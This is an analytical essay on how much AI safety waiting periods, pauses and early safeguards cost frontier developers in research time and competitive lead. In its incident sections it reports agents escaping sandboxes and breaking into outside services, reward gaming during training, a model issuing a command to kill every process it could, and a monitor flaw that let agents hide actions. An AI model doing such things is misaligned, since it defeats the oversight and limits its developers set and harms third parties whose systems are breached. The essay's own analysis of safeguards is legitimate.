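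If AI help doubles a developer's pace over a year, a 14-day waiting period would leave it about 10 days behind at the end of that year, and a 90-day period would leave it about two months behind. With a nine-month lag, it would work about 40% slower than it could with its newest model, at least at first.

### The AI Futures Project's simulation

The AI Futures Project estimates how much waiting periods would delay two milestones: full automation of AI research, when an AI system matches the best human researchers in the field, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. The estimates come from the AI Futures Model, a simulation of how AI progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research.

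According to Lifland, a 14-day wait would delay the first milestone by a median of about two weeks and the second by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by a median of about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months.

| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
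| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Some of the assumptions behind these figures make them higher. The 60 to 90 day estimate is based on the rule starting in January 2027 and covering every incremental improvement, assumptions Lifland calls generous. The proposed law would cover only significant advances, would take time to pass, and might take effect after some of the progress it was meant to slow. The 14-day estimate is based on developers following the rule throughout takeoff, the period in which AI increasingly automates its own development. Anthropic has adopted that rule only as an experiment.

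The figures are also medians of wide distributions. The group members' median dates for an earlier milestone, when AI can replace all human software engineers, range from 2027 to 2030. A rule that starts in January 2027 would be in force for far longer before these milestones if the later date is right.

### Why the formula and the simulation differ

The estimates of 1.4 days and two weeks differ by a factor of ten mostly because 1.4 days is the delay from one wait for one model, while the simulation adds up the delays from every wait until a distant milestone. Ten ordinary steps at 1.4 days each would add up to two weeks.

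Under the logarithmic version of the formula, a 14-day wait causes a total delay of 14 days if the research speed-up grows about 2.7 times over the period, and 28 days if it grows about 7.4 times. METR's evidence suggests that Anthropic's speed-up is now between about 1.6 and 2. The simulated delays would then match a speed-up of roughly 4 to 5 when AI research becomes fully automated and 12 to 15 when AI can do nearly all white-collar work. The simulated delays for longer waits suggest somewhat smaller growth, which fits with the formula overestimating the delay when waits are long.

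These speed-ups were worked out backwards from an approximate formula, and those in the simulation may be larger. The formula overstates the delay if the pace multiplies during a single wait, so a larger speed-up would be needed to produce the same delay. Still, the estimates show what a reader would have to believe to expect such a delay. Someone who expects the speed-up to rise from 2 to 3 and then stop should expect a 14-day rule to cause about 6 days of delay in total, and a 90-day rule about 36. Naam, who thinks benchmark scores exaggerate progress on real work, would presumably choose numbers like these.

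The AI Futures Project counts this dependence as an advantage. A waiting period has the largest effect if AI starts to improve itself rapidly, which is when the group most wants to slow progress, and people who doubt that this will happen should expect to lose little from it. The group expects a nine-month lag to allow faster progress at low levels of capability, and slower progress at high levels, than a rule that limits computing for AI research.

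A wait also limits how quickly one model can help build the next. If each model in a chain helps build its successor, the chain can grow by at most 26 models a year with a 14-day wait, six with a 60-day wait, and four with a 90-day wait. At Anthropic's current rate, a 14-day wait does not yet slow this process, but a 60-day wait would. According to Global News, Amodei defends the short wait on similar grounds, saying that even a limited delay keeps a new model from starting on the next generation immediately.

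### Is 14 days trivial?

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants AI companies to stop building more powerful systems, thinks the rule is almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that once AI starts to improve itself, it would be beyond human control after six more generations of Claude. Six 14-day waits would delay that loss of control by 84 days.

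He makes clear that this figure is an upper limit. It assumes that no progress happens during the waits and that no improvements accumulate for use afterwards, and he suspects that six generations may be too many. If researchers instead kept working with the previous model, six ordinary steps would delay research by about 8 days, and six steps that each doubled the pace would delay it by 42. The arithmetic supports his complaint more strongly than his example does.

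Häggström also objects that Anthropic asks for a law requiring waits of 60 to 90 days but will not impose them on itself without guarantees that OpenAI and others will do the same. He holds that a company which might destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay that. Whether a longer unilateral wait would achieve much depends on what rivals do in the meantime.

Lifland also wants a longer wait, but he calls the 14-day commitment non-negligible. The group estimates that it would delay dangerous capabilities more than Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining, if the company kept to it throughout takeoff. He also sees a short wait as useful practice, because a developer will have worked out how to determine when training ends, restrict access and separate safety work from capability research before a longer wait becomes compulsory.

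Part of the disagreement is about the purpose of a waiting period. annawang sees it as time for testing, so a wait succeeds if the tests find faults and research barely slows. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave a different aim in September: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." By that standard, a wait that sets a developer back by one or two days per model has failed. The AI Futures Project believes that many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risks very small, and considers even a delay of several months only a first step.

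An advocate therefore can't claim both that a waiting period does almost no harm to a developer and that it slows dangerous progress a great deal, because in this case the harm and the slowdown are the same lost research. A short wait can still give safety researchers a head start with little loss of progress. If capability research loses 1.4 days while safety staff have the new model to themselves for 14, they get about ten days of sole access for each day of progress lost. The ratio is higher when each new model is a smaller improvement on the last, and it falls to two to one for a model that doubles the pace of research.

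## What adding safeguards late has cost

Gates and waiting periods delay research a little with every new model, but skipping them may delay it more if an accident forces the developer to stop work while it builds the missing protection. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Over the next ten weeks, OpenAI stopped parts of its research several times, and Anthropic halted some work after incidents of its own.

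### OpenAI's stoppages from July to October

On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down its container service, which runs the software environments used in training. The stoppages that followed overlapped, and none halted all of the company's research.

| Dates in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| From 20 July | Frontier-model inference in research clusters, wherever a run could execute code or use tools that reach the internet | Limited code execution, which returned fairly quickly |
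| About two weeks after the incident | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment | Other research and customer products |
| Until 28 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| From 7 August | Astra work that did not meet new security controls | Astra work that did, and work on other models |
| 20 September to 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Work on less capable models |

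The largest run resumed 39 days after the July shutdown, and on 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. The two-week pause covered only certain Astra training, though Ruwitch's *OpenAI says it will slow its AI model development* described it as a pause in developing Astra. Most of the Astra computing that continued went to testing the new safeguards.

Under the Astra restrictions, announced in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), each kind of work could restart once engineers had moved it to a more secure environment. Safety and alignment work moved first.

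Reports disagree about when the September halt began. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident behind it to 2 September. But OpenAI's statement, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, puts the restart on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. That means it began on 20 September, which is also the date IT之家 gives for the incident. A halt that began on 2 September would have lasted 29 days.

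### How much research OpenAI lost

In its August statement about "great cost and delays", OpenAI did not say how many days the delays lasted. Mia Glaese, who oversees the company's model evaluations, told Ruwitch that the response had been an "all-hands-on-deck effort" but also gave no number of days.

According to computing records that OpenAI published in September, computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply after 20 July, while teams rebuilt their workflows. In the week after the restrictions of 7 August, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

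Those percentages imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the computing in the workloads OpenAI analyzed. For every 100 units of that computing, Astra work lost about 15 and other models gained about 13, so the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI concludes that researchers found other uses for the chips they could no longer use for Astra.

Research may have suffered even though the chips stayed busy, because an experiment on an older model can teach less about the newest one. If researchers learned 60% as much from each unit of substitute work, the 13 units would be worth about 8, and the week's loss would be about 7% of the whole. The records also start at a low point, because the July shutdown had already cut the computing available for reinforcement learning.

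A rough estimate of the total depends on what share of research progress each stoppage prevented. The shares below are guesses, and the estimate also assumes that the two-week pause started on 20 July.

| Period | Length | Assumed share of progress lost | Progress lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause | 14 days | 50% | 7 days |
| Rest of the hold on the largest run | 25 days | 20% | 5 days |
| September halt | 11 days | 60% | 6.6 days |
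| **Total** | **50 days** | | **18.6 days** |

If each share were half as large, the estimated loss would be about 9 days of progress, and if work had stopped completely, it would be 50. On the middle estimate, OpenAI lost about 18 days of progress in ten weeks, as much as it would have lost to 13 14-day waits for ordinary new models, at 1.4 days each.

### What Anthropic spent before and after its incidents

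On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. As a result, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused the higher-risk environments, or sets of practice tasks, that it uses for reinforcement learning on those models. That pause lasted several weeks, and some environments still needed a manual review or a better classifier when the post appeared. In mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report.

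The August post also mentions roughly 150 product engineers whom Anthropic moved to security, reliability and privacy work. The transfers were part of a company-wide effort that began in early April, so the July incidents did not cause them. The effort started after the security team decided that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defenses. Some researchers left pretraining and reinforcement learning to join it, and product teams stopped developing most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work. If the 150 engineers spent an average of ten weeks on it, the effort took about 29 person-years, mostly from products rather than capability research.

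Anthropic also lost time to early safeguards in its training. In February it threw away three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards. It returned to a checkpoint from before the problem and changed the environments. In April it froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system that manages them. Reviewers flagged more than 10% of the environments during the freeze, and Anthropic put them back only after repairs.

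Catching the fault early in the February case limited the loss to three days of training, which is small for a large run. Anthropic did not notice a similar tendency in an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, until late in training, when returning to a clean checkpoint would have meant discarding far more work.

But the spring effort did not prevent the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July. They happened in an outside evaluator's environment, where someone had mistakenly left internet access open, and the effort had focused on Anthropic's own systems. The company had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but for most it reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. Anthropic therefore had to add more safeguards in August, after the incidents.

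### Would an end-of-training trigger have prevented the stoppages?

All but one of the known failures arose during training or testing, but safeguards that start at the end of training mainly cover what happens afterwards, when staff use the finished model.

A waiting period would not have stopped the July break-in, because the break-in began during a test and such rules allow testing. According to OpenAI (2026), one of the models was an internal research prototype that the company never meant to release, so safeguards tied to release would never have applied to it. A rule requiring safeguards from the end of training could have helped only if the prototype had finished training and the rule had required isolation and live monitoring during tests.

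OpenAI later tested the safeguards that were protecting its public products at the time of the incident and said they would have prevented it. If so, OpenAI could have avoided weeks of stoppages by running those safeguards during its internal tests, which is the best argument in the 2026 record for applying safeguards earlier.

That claim should be discounted somewhat, because OpenAI tested its own safeguards after it knew what the agents had done. Testers also remove some safeguards on purpose, since they can't measure how well a model attacks if it refuses to. Anthropic's models likewise ran without their cybersecurity safeguards in the incidents it reported. Monitoring can stay on during such tests, but it isn't foolproof. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety evaluator, found a flaw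 in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

The September incident came from a model that was still in training, so an end-of-training trigger would not yet have applied. It happened 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run under its new security requirements. Safeguards that were stricter and started earlier than the trigger would require were already in place, and they did not prevent the incident.

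An evaluation gate could make incidents like Anthropic's more common, because it requires more tests of new models, some with reduced safeguards. The tests therefore need their own protections. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to run cybersecurity tests without internet access by default, to let the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test, and to monitor every run live. These steps add some work to each gate.

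The exception is a model built to work on long tasks, which OpenAI described in July. When some OpenAI staff had access to it, the model took unwanted actions that the company's pre-deployment tests had not caught. In one incident, according to IT Brief, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out first. OpenAI withdrew access, built new monitoring and replayed earlier sessions, in which the new system caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI then restored limited access with deliberately cautious controls, which it later loosened to reduce needless interruptions.

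An end-of-training trigger would have applied to this model, but the case supports only part of the proposal. A gate would have let the model through because the existing tests missed the problem. Monitoring from the first day might have caught it, but OpenAI developed its monitors by studying what the model had done in use, so some of the delay was probably needed to learn which behavior to look for.

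### What a fair comparison needs

The stoppages of 2026 are large and well documented, while most delays from early safeguards are small and hard to see. Setting one against the other is misleading without the chance that early safeguards prevent an incident. Let *p*ₗ be the yearly chance of a serious incident when a developer adds safeguards late, and *D*ₗ the days of progress that one incident loses. Let *p*ₑ and *D*ₑ be the same quantities with early safeguards, and *C* the days of progress that the early safeguards themselves lose each year. Early safeguards save research time if

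*p*ₗ × *D*ₗ − *p*ₑ × *D*ₑ > *C*.

The rough estimate is that OpenAI lost 12 days to the July incident and about 7 to the September one, which happened after the company had strengthened its safeguards. If the developer would have paid for monitoring anyway, *C* is about 6 days, based on four 14-day waits a year at 1.4 days each. The chances below are invented.

| Assumption | Yearly chance of an incident: late, early | Days saved by fewer or shorter stoppages | Net result after the 6 days |
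|---|---|---|---|
| Early safeguards prevent most incidents | 100%, 30% | 9.9 | 3.9 days gained |
| They shorten stoppages but prevent nothing | 100%, 100% | 5 | 1 day lost |
| Incidents are rare anyway | 20%, 10% | 1.7 | 4.3 days lost |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all reported security breaches involving their agents in 2026, according to Ruwitch, so the chance of an incident without early safeguards is probably high at present. No leading developer has kept full safeguards in force from the end of every training run for a year, so there is no observed incident rate with early safeguards for comparison.

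Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that models had cheated in or could cheat in. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. This suggests that removing faulty environments lowers the chance of an incident, but the experiment does not show by how much, because an ordinary training run contains a far smaller proportion of faulty tasks.

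OpenAI compared two of its models on a test based on the July incident. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden systems in 56% of trials, and Astra never did. OpenAI attributes the difference to changes throughout Astra's training. The improvement may not carry over to new models, since GPT-6.1 Astra later failed internal tests of whether it stayed within its authority.

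The difference between 12 days and 7 is also uncertain. Better monitoring may be why the September halt was much shorter than the summer hold on the largest run, since OpenAI caught the problem within minutes. But the September model gained only limited internet access, a milder failure than breaking into other companies. By then, OpenAI had also finished much of the rebuilding that had delayed its research in August.

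OpenAI should have to do that rebuilding only once, and a developer that starts early has to do similar engineering, so the work counts toward the cost of starting early as well as starting late. The extra cost of starting late was the delay to training that was paused during the rebuilding, and perhaps the expense of working in a hurry.

Some of the work will recur, however. During the September halt, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its defenses. The agents escaped sandboxes and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings. One of the flaws the exercise uncovered was in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool. More capable models will probably find flaws that these agents missed, so developers will have to keep strengthening old environments. Monitoring also continues, with an overhead of roughly 20%.

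A comparison in research days leaves out the effects of incidents on other people. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, and Ruwitch reported in August that Alabama's attorney general was investigating the company. The comparison also leaves out halts longer than any developer has had, such as one a court or regulator might impose. If early safeguards removed a 2% yearly chance of a six-month standstill, they would save an average of 3.6 days of progress a year, more than half of what the four waits take.

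## Whether a developer that acts alone falls behind

If a developer's safeguards delay it by a day and its rivals aren't delayed, the nearest rival gets a day closer. In an 80,000 Hours podcast, Rodriguez (2026) says many people expect a company that slows down alone to fall behind, because every week it holds back, other companies can release a better model and win over its customers, investors and best researchers. So even if every company agreed that a slowdown would make AI safer, none would want to go first. She expects this pressure to get much worse as AI takes over more of the research.

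### How short the leads are

OpenAI's GPT-4 ranked first on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the research group Epoch AI's measure of model capability, for about a year. After Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times up to June 2026, and the median model led for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

Some of those changes were probably between models from the same company. In Epoch AI's list of leading reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 directly follows o1-mini, and o3-pro directly follows o3. A company can therefore keep the lead longer than any one of its models does. The count also covers only public models, so a developer with a better model in internal use may be further ahead than its ranking suggests.

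A model's lead in score can be converted into a lead in time, which is different from how long the model stays at the top. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point equals about 26 days of progress. In mid-September 2026, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 162. Astra's two-point lead over Fable 5.1, Anthropic's best public model, was therefore about 52 days.

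That estimate is rough because the scores are uncertain by several points. The 90% confidence interval for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, is 4.7 points wide, equal to about four months of progress. Astra led on mathematics but not on software engineering, which may matter more for AI research.

The estimate fits Amodei's view that the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. It also fits what happened in November, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released new frontier models within ten days.

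### What four waits a year do to a 60-day lead

Suppose a developer is 60 days ahead of its nearest rival and trains four new models a year. It keeps each one out of capability research for 14 days, and the rival does nothing similar. These waits total 56 days a year, and the more they slow research, the more of its lead the developer loses.

| During each wait | Progress lost in a year | Lead left after a year |
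|---|---|---|
| Research runs 10% slower, on the previous model | 5.6 days | 54.4 days |
| Research runs at half speed, because each new model doubles the pace | 28 days | 32 days |
| Research stops | 56 days | 4 days |

The lead would last more than ten years if research runs 10% slower during the waits, and about 13 months if research stops during them. Someone who says that a 14-day rule would destroy a developer's lead is probably assuming that research nearly stops.

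Longer waits use up the lead faster. At the same 10% loss, four 60-day waits would set the developer back 24 days a year. Four 90-day waits would set it back 36 days a year, which would use up the whole lead in 20 months.

The example assumes that the two companies otherwise improve their models at the same speed. A developer that improves its models 2% faster than its rival gains about 7 days a year, more than the 5.6 days it loses to the waits. Ordinary differences in staff, chips and luck are probably larger than 2%, so the effect of a 14-day rule would be hard to see in the rankings.

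### Does a lost month grow?

Rodriguez argues that a pause will set a developer back further as AI does more of the research, and gives the example of OpenAI pausing for a month. Today, its competitors would get about a month ahead. But if Anthropic's AI could do all the work of AI research, thousands of copies could do several months' worth of research in that month, improving as they went. OpenAI says that its agents already do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work.

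In this scenario, the gap in capability would grow even if OpenAI reached each stage just one month after Anthropic. Customers compare the models they can buy on a given day, so OpenAI would lose more sales from a one-month lag when progress is fast.

The gap in time grows only if being ahead helps a company move faster, for instance because its extra revenue buys more chips or its success attracts better researchers. It shrinks if rivals learn from the leader's products. The top model has changed so often since 2024 that small leads do not seem to grow into large ones. But for most of that time, AI did much less of the research than it does now.

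Rodriguez's example also assumes a complete pause. A developer that keeps using its previous model during a 14-day wait initially loses about a tenth as much, and the argument about compounding then applies to that smaller loss.

### What Anthropic told investors

In October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus, a document that describes a company's business and risks before it sells shares to the public. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic warned in the prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost revenue. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports a similar warning that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave the company behind its rivals.

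Anthropic faces legal risk if its prospectus misleads investors, so it has good reason to list anything that might go wrong. KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026) reports that the risks fill 93 pages and include failing to retain key staff and catastrophic misuse of AI. The warning about competitors therefore shows that Anthropic thinks safety measures could make it fall behind, but not how likely that is or how far behind it would fall.

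Anthropic said in a draft of its prospectus that new models drive customers' usage, and therefore revenue, according to Wang and Soni (2026) in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. It also described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier.

Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% in three months, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which calls this growth slow by the company's standards. The post attributes it mainly to models that customers disliked and an impressive rival, Astra, although seasonal habits may also have played a part. If that is right, customers respond to model quality within a few months. This matters most for safeguards that delay releases rather than internal use, because customers do not see which model a developer's researchers are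 using.

Money for research is a smaller worry, at least for Anthropic. The company held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to thezvi, so it could lose a good deal of revenue before it had to cut research. But it has agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel. If a safeguard left chips idle, Anthropic would still have to pay for them.

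Investors did not treat the delay announced in November as a serious loss. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day, at $98.85, after falling below their $83 offer price the week before. Tech Trenches notes that MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding the company that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares. The rise therefore does not show that investors welcomed the delay.

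### The six-week pretraining delay

Amodei's claim that a six-week delay is very substantial makes sense if leads last only a few months, since six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead. But Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's simulation, the median effect on the arrival of dangerous capabilities is only two to three days, which he says is probably a slight underestimate.

The two figures are far apart because Amodei is counting the time until Anthropic starts its next large pretraining run, and Lifland is counting the time until AI reaches dangerous abilities. While the run waits, Anthropic's researchers can still improve their training methods, run experiments on the chips set aside for pretraining, and continue reinforcement learning on existing models. By January they should have better methods, so the model may be better than the one Anthropic would have started training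 in November.

Customers could still notice the whole delay. A six-week delay to the next generation of Claude would last nearly as long as the median model stays at the top of Epoch's index. Anthropic could therefore miss a period at the top of the index, even though the delay would hardly change the date at which AI becomes dangerous.

Neither figure is a measurement. Amodei has an interest in making the sacrifice look large. The AI Futures Project wants a much longer slowdown, and its simulation depends on contested assumptions about how quickly AI will speed up research. The simulated delay also covers only the postponed run, so it leaves out any research that the more than 100 employees Anthropic moved to safety work would otherwise have done.

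Outsiders can't check that the delay happened because, according to Tech Trenches, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the new run begin. The blogger still believes the company postponed something, because its prospectus had already disclosed that it "recently" delayed a pretraining run by more than a month. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic says that no safety incident prompted the decision and that it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

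If the simulation is roughly right, the six-week delay sets Anthropic back about as much as two ordinary 14-day waits, which set it back 1.4 days each. A wait slows Anthropic more per day because it restricts the tool that researchers use for nearly everything, while the six-week delay restricts one training run.

### The Mythos hold

According to the Russian technology site iXBT, in *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026), Amodei said that Anthropic had planned to release Claude Mythos to the public in February 2026 but spent four more months building protections against misuse. In an October post on X, quoted by Tech Trenches, he wrote that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

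It is not clear that the lead was that long. Mythos Preview beat its rivals on 17 of the 18 benchmarks in Anthropic's own table, according to R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026). On SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, it scored 77.8%, against 57.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The gap was tiny on other tests, such as a set of hard science questions on which it scored 94.5%, against 94.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

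thezvi's *Claude Mythos #3* reports that Naam converted Mythos's score to Epoch's scale and found Mythos only narrowly ahead of OpenAI's models. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that Naam's analysis is meaningful. Mythos may have been several months ahead of its rivals on the coding tests, but it was much closer to them on Naam's broader comparison.

Anthropic's staff used Mythos during at least the early part of the hold. They had an early version from 24 February and were using the model widely by April. Anthropic noted in the system card that its measurements did not yet reflect any effect of Mythos on its own research, and thezvi expected one to appear only after another few months. These accounts don't cover every week until June, but Anthropic described a limit on public access and did not mention one on its researchers.

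So the lead that Amodei says Anthropic gave up was mostly its lead in the market. Some of that loss might have happened anyway. R&D World suggests that a shortage of computing power also shaped the decision. If so, Anthropic could not have served Mythos to everyone in February. Anthropic also planned to charge participants in its cybersecurity program for Mythos, at five times the price of its Opus model, after covering the first $100 million of use, according to Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic's new AI model?* (2026).

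Anthropic's revenue kept growing while it withheld Mythos, its best model. Mint reports that the company's annualized revenue was $30 billion by 6 April, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. Revenue might have grown faster with Mythos on sale, but Anthropic did not lose its customers.

Safeguards triggered at the end of training would have limited what staff could do with Mythos in February and March, when staff estimates suggest that it doubled their productivity, but they need not have delayed the public release. The Mythos hold delayed that release, so it doesn't show that early safeguards make a developer lose its lead.

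### What rivals did in the meantime

On 8 April, the day after Anthropic announced that it would not release Mythos, Meta introduced a model called Muse Spark. According to R&D World, Muse Spark scored 52 on an index run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, compared with 53 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 57 for the leading models from Google and OpenAI. With Mythos unreleased, Meta was one point behind the best Claude model on the list.

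When OpenAI slowed its training in August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted the two companies. The headline's contrast doesn't show that Meta sped up because OpenAI had slowed down.

OpenAI did not lose the lead either. Its stoppages began on 20 July, and by mid-September OpenAI's Astra had the top score on Epoch's index. This is only weak evidence that pauses are harmless, because OpenAI was already testing Astra in early August, so any lost research would show up in later models.

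Google's busiest period was the autumn, when it released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post on the partisan site Freedom Bunker. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents. During the same weeks, OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic had put off its next pretraining run. In September, a Google manager had said the company was seeing early signs of AI improving itself.

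Frontier models take months to build, so Google must have started work on these before it could know about most of its rivals' delays. Its releases show that a large competitor carried on at its own pace. That is enough to shorten the lead of a developer that delays, even if no rival speeds up to take advantage.

Anthropic also kept releasing models. Tech Trenches points out that it launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, before it paused general releases of new frontier models. The six-week delay can't affect what customers buy until the next generation is due.

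OpenAI had already slowed down over the summer when Wang and Soni reported that some analysts thought no leading developer would do so if it might give rivals an advantage. Anthropic slowed down in the autumn. Most of the stoppages followed incidents, though, and no voluntary one has lasted long enough to test whether a company would continue it after seeing a rival pull ahead.

### Safety rules that depend on what rivals do

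Both companies' safety policies take competition into account. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework to say that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Its announcement said that it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its own safeguards more protective. Rodriguez sums up the policy as permission to cut corners whenever someone else does, which omits these conditions.

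The last condition doesn't guarantee much, because a company can be more protective than a rival with no safeguards and still have very few. The clause is also hard to apply before release. OpenAI can test the models a rival sells, but it can't easily find out which unreleased models the rival's staff are using, or under what rules.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 took effect in February 2026. An earlier version had committed the company to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the new version dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to Askayo's paraphrase in *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), Anthropic also says in the policy that some future safeguards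 may be difficult or impossible without collective action across the industry.

Epoch's scores suggest that leads are short, so a condition like that may rarely apply. In September, Anthropic's best public model scored two points below OpenAI's. Anthropic still decided to delay pretraining, which went beyond what the condition seems to require.

These clauses are evidence that developers expect to lose ground by acting alone. They also make each company's safeguards depend partly on the least careful company at the frontier, so weaker safeguards are more likely to spread. The competitive loss from an end-of-training trigger depends partly on whether the developer could suspend it when a rival pulls ahead. If it could, its largest possible loss is smaller, but so is the protection, because the developer would be most likely to drop the safeguard when competition is fiercest.

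According to thezvi, Anthropic's prospectus described most measures for slowing down as steps for the whole industry to take together. A month later, Anthropic adopted the 14-day wait alone. Tech Trenches notes that an earlier pledge in June applied only if every rival did the same, and that the new rule drops this condition but lets Anthropic decide when it has done enough.

### Can safeguards help a developer compete?

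Amodei thinks that a careful company can do well and pull others along. In his September essay, he described Anthropic's aim as "to make safety something on which AI companies compete", which he calls a race to the top. His November essay describes one way this works in hiring. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

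The only evidence for this is Amodei's account, which gives no numbers. thezvi points out that people who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to say its safety practices attracted them. Rivals may therefore overestimate how much recruits care about safety.

A developer would also need quite a few extra recruits to make up for even a short wait. In the 60-day example, the developer loses 5.6 days to waiting, or about 1.5% of a year's progress. If 1% more researchers raised progress by 0.3%, a figure invented for illustration, the developer would need about 5% more researchers to make up the loss. For a research staff of 1,000, that is about 50 people who would not have joined without the waiting period.

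Anthropic expects customers to value safety. It wrote in its draft prospectus that "the market will reward it", but it also told investors that the returns on its safety spending were unclear, according to Wang and Soni. Its revenue seems to follow the quality of its models more than its reputation for caution. A waiting period for internal research is especially unlikely to win customers, because it doesn't change the product they buy.

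The second reply is that an incident can set a developer back more than a delay would. OpenAI may have lost about 18 days of progress to its stoppages, several times what it would lose to four 14-day waits. But a developer's safeguards protect it only from its own failures. KSAT reports that Anthropic told investors a serious incident at any AI company could bring a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses" that would hurt Anthropic's business.

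If three developers each have an independent 30% chance a year of an incident bad enough to make regulators halt all of them, the chance of a halt that year is about 66%. If one developer cuts its chance to 10%, the chance of a halt falls to about 56%. That developer bears the whole burden of its safeguards, while its rivals get the same reduction in the risk of a halt without doing anything. The developer also lowers its risk of losses that would fall on it alone, such as having to rebuild its systems after a break-in.

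The third reply is that rivals may copy the practice, which would end the disadvantage. The clearest recent case is access for outside evaluators, which Anthropic promised in September and OpenAI then matched. But outside evaluators hardly slow research, so the promise was easy to copy. thezvi also reports that neither company has fully kept it.

Copying a waiting period would be harder, and OpenAI has not done so. On the day Anthropic announced its rule, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a statement calling for limits on superintelligence. According to Tech Trenches, they did not specify a threshold, timeline or enforcement body.

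In the example, a developer that adopted the 14-day rule alone would lose 5.6 days of its lead in the first year. If a rival then copied the rule, the developer would lose no more of its lead over that rival. If nobody copied it, the developer would keep losing 5.6 days a year. Going first therefore risks little when the waits are short. With 90-day waits, the developer would lose 36 days in the first year.

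A company may not need to be in front to set an example. thezvi notes that Amodei accepts that a developer can run a "race to the top" on safety from second place. thezvi also argues that Anthropic, by racing to build more powerful models, encourages others to do the same. If Amodei is right about second place, losing a few days of lead would do little harm to Anthropic's safety strategy, although it would still matter to its sales.

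## Common rules for all US developers and the lead over China

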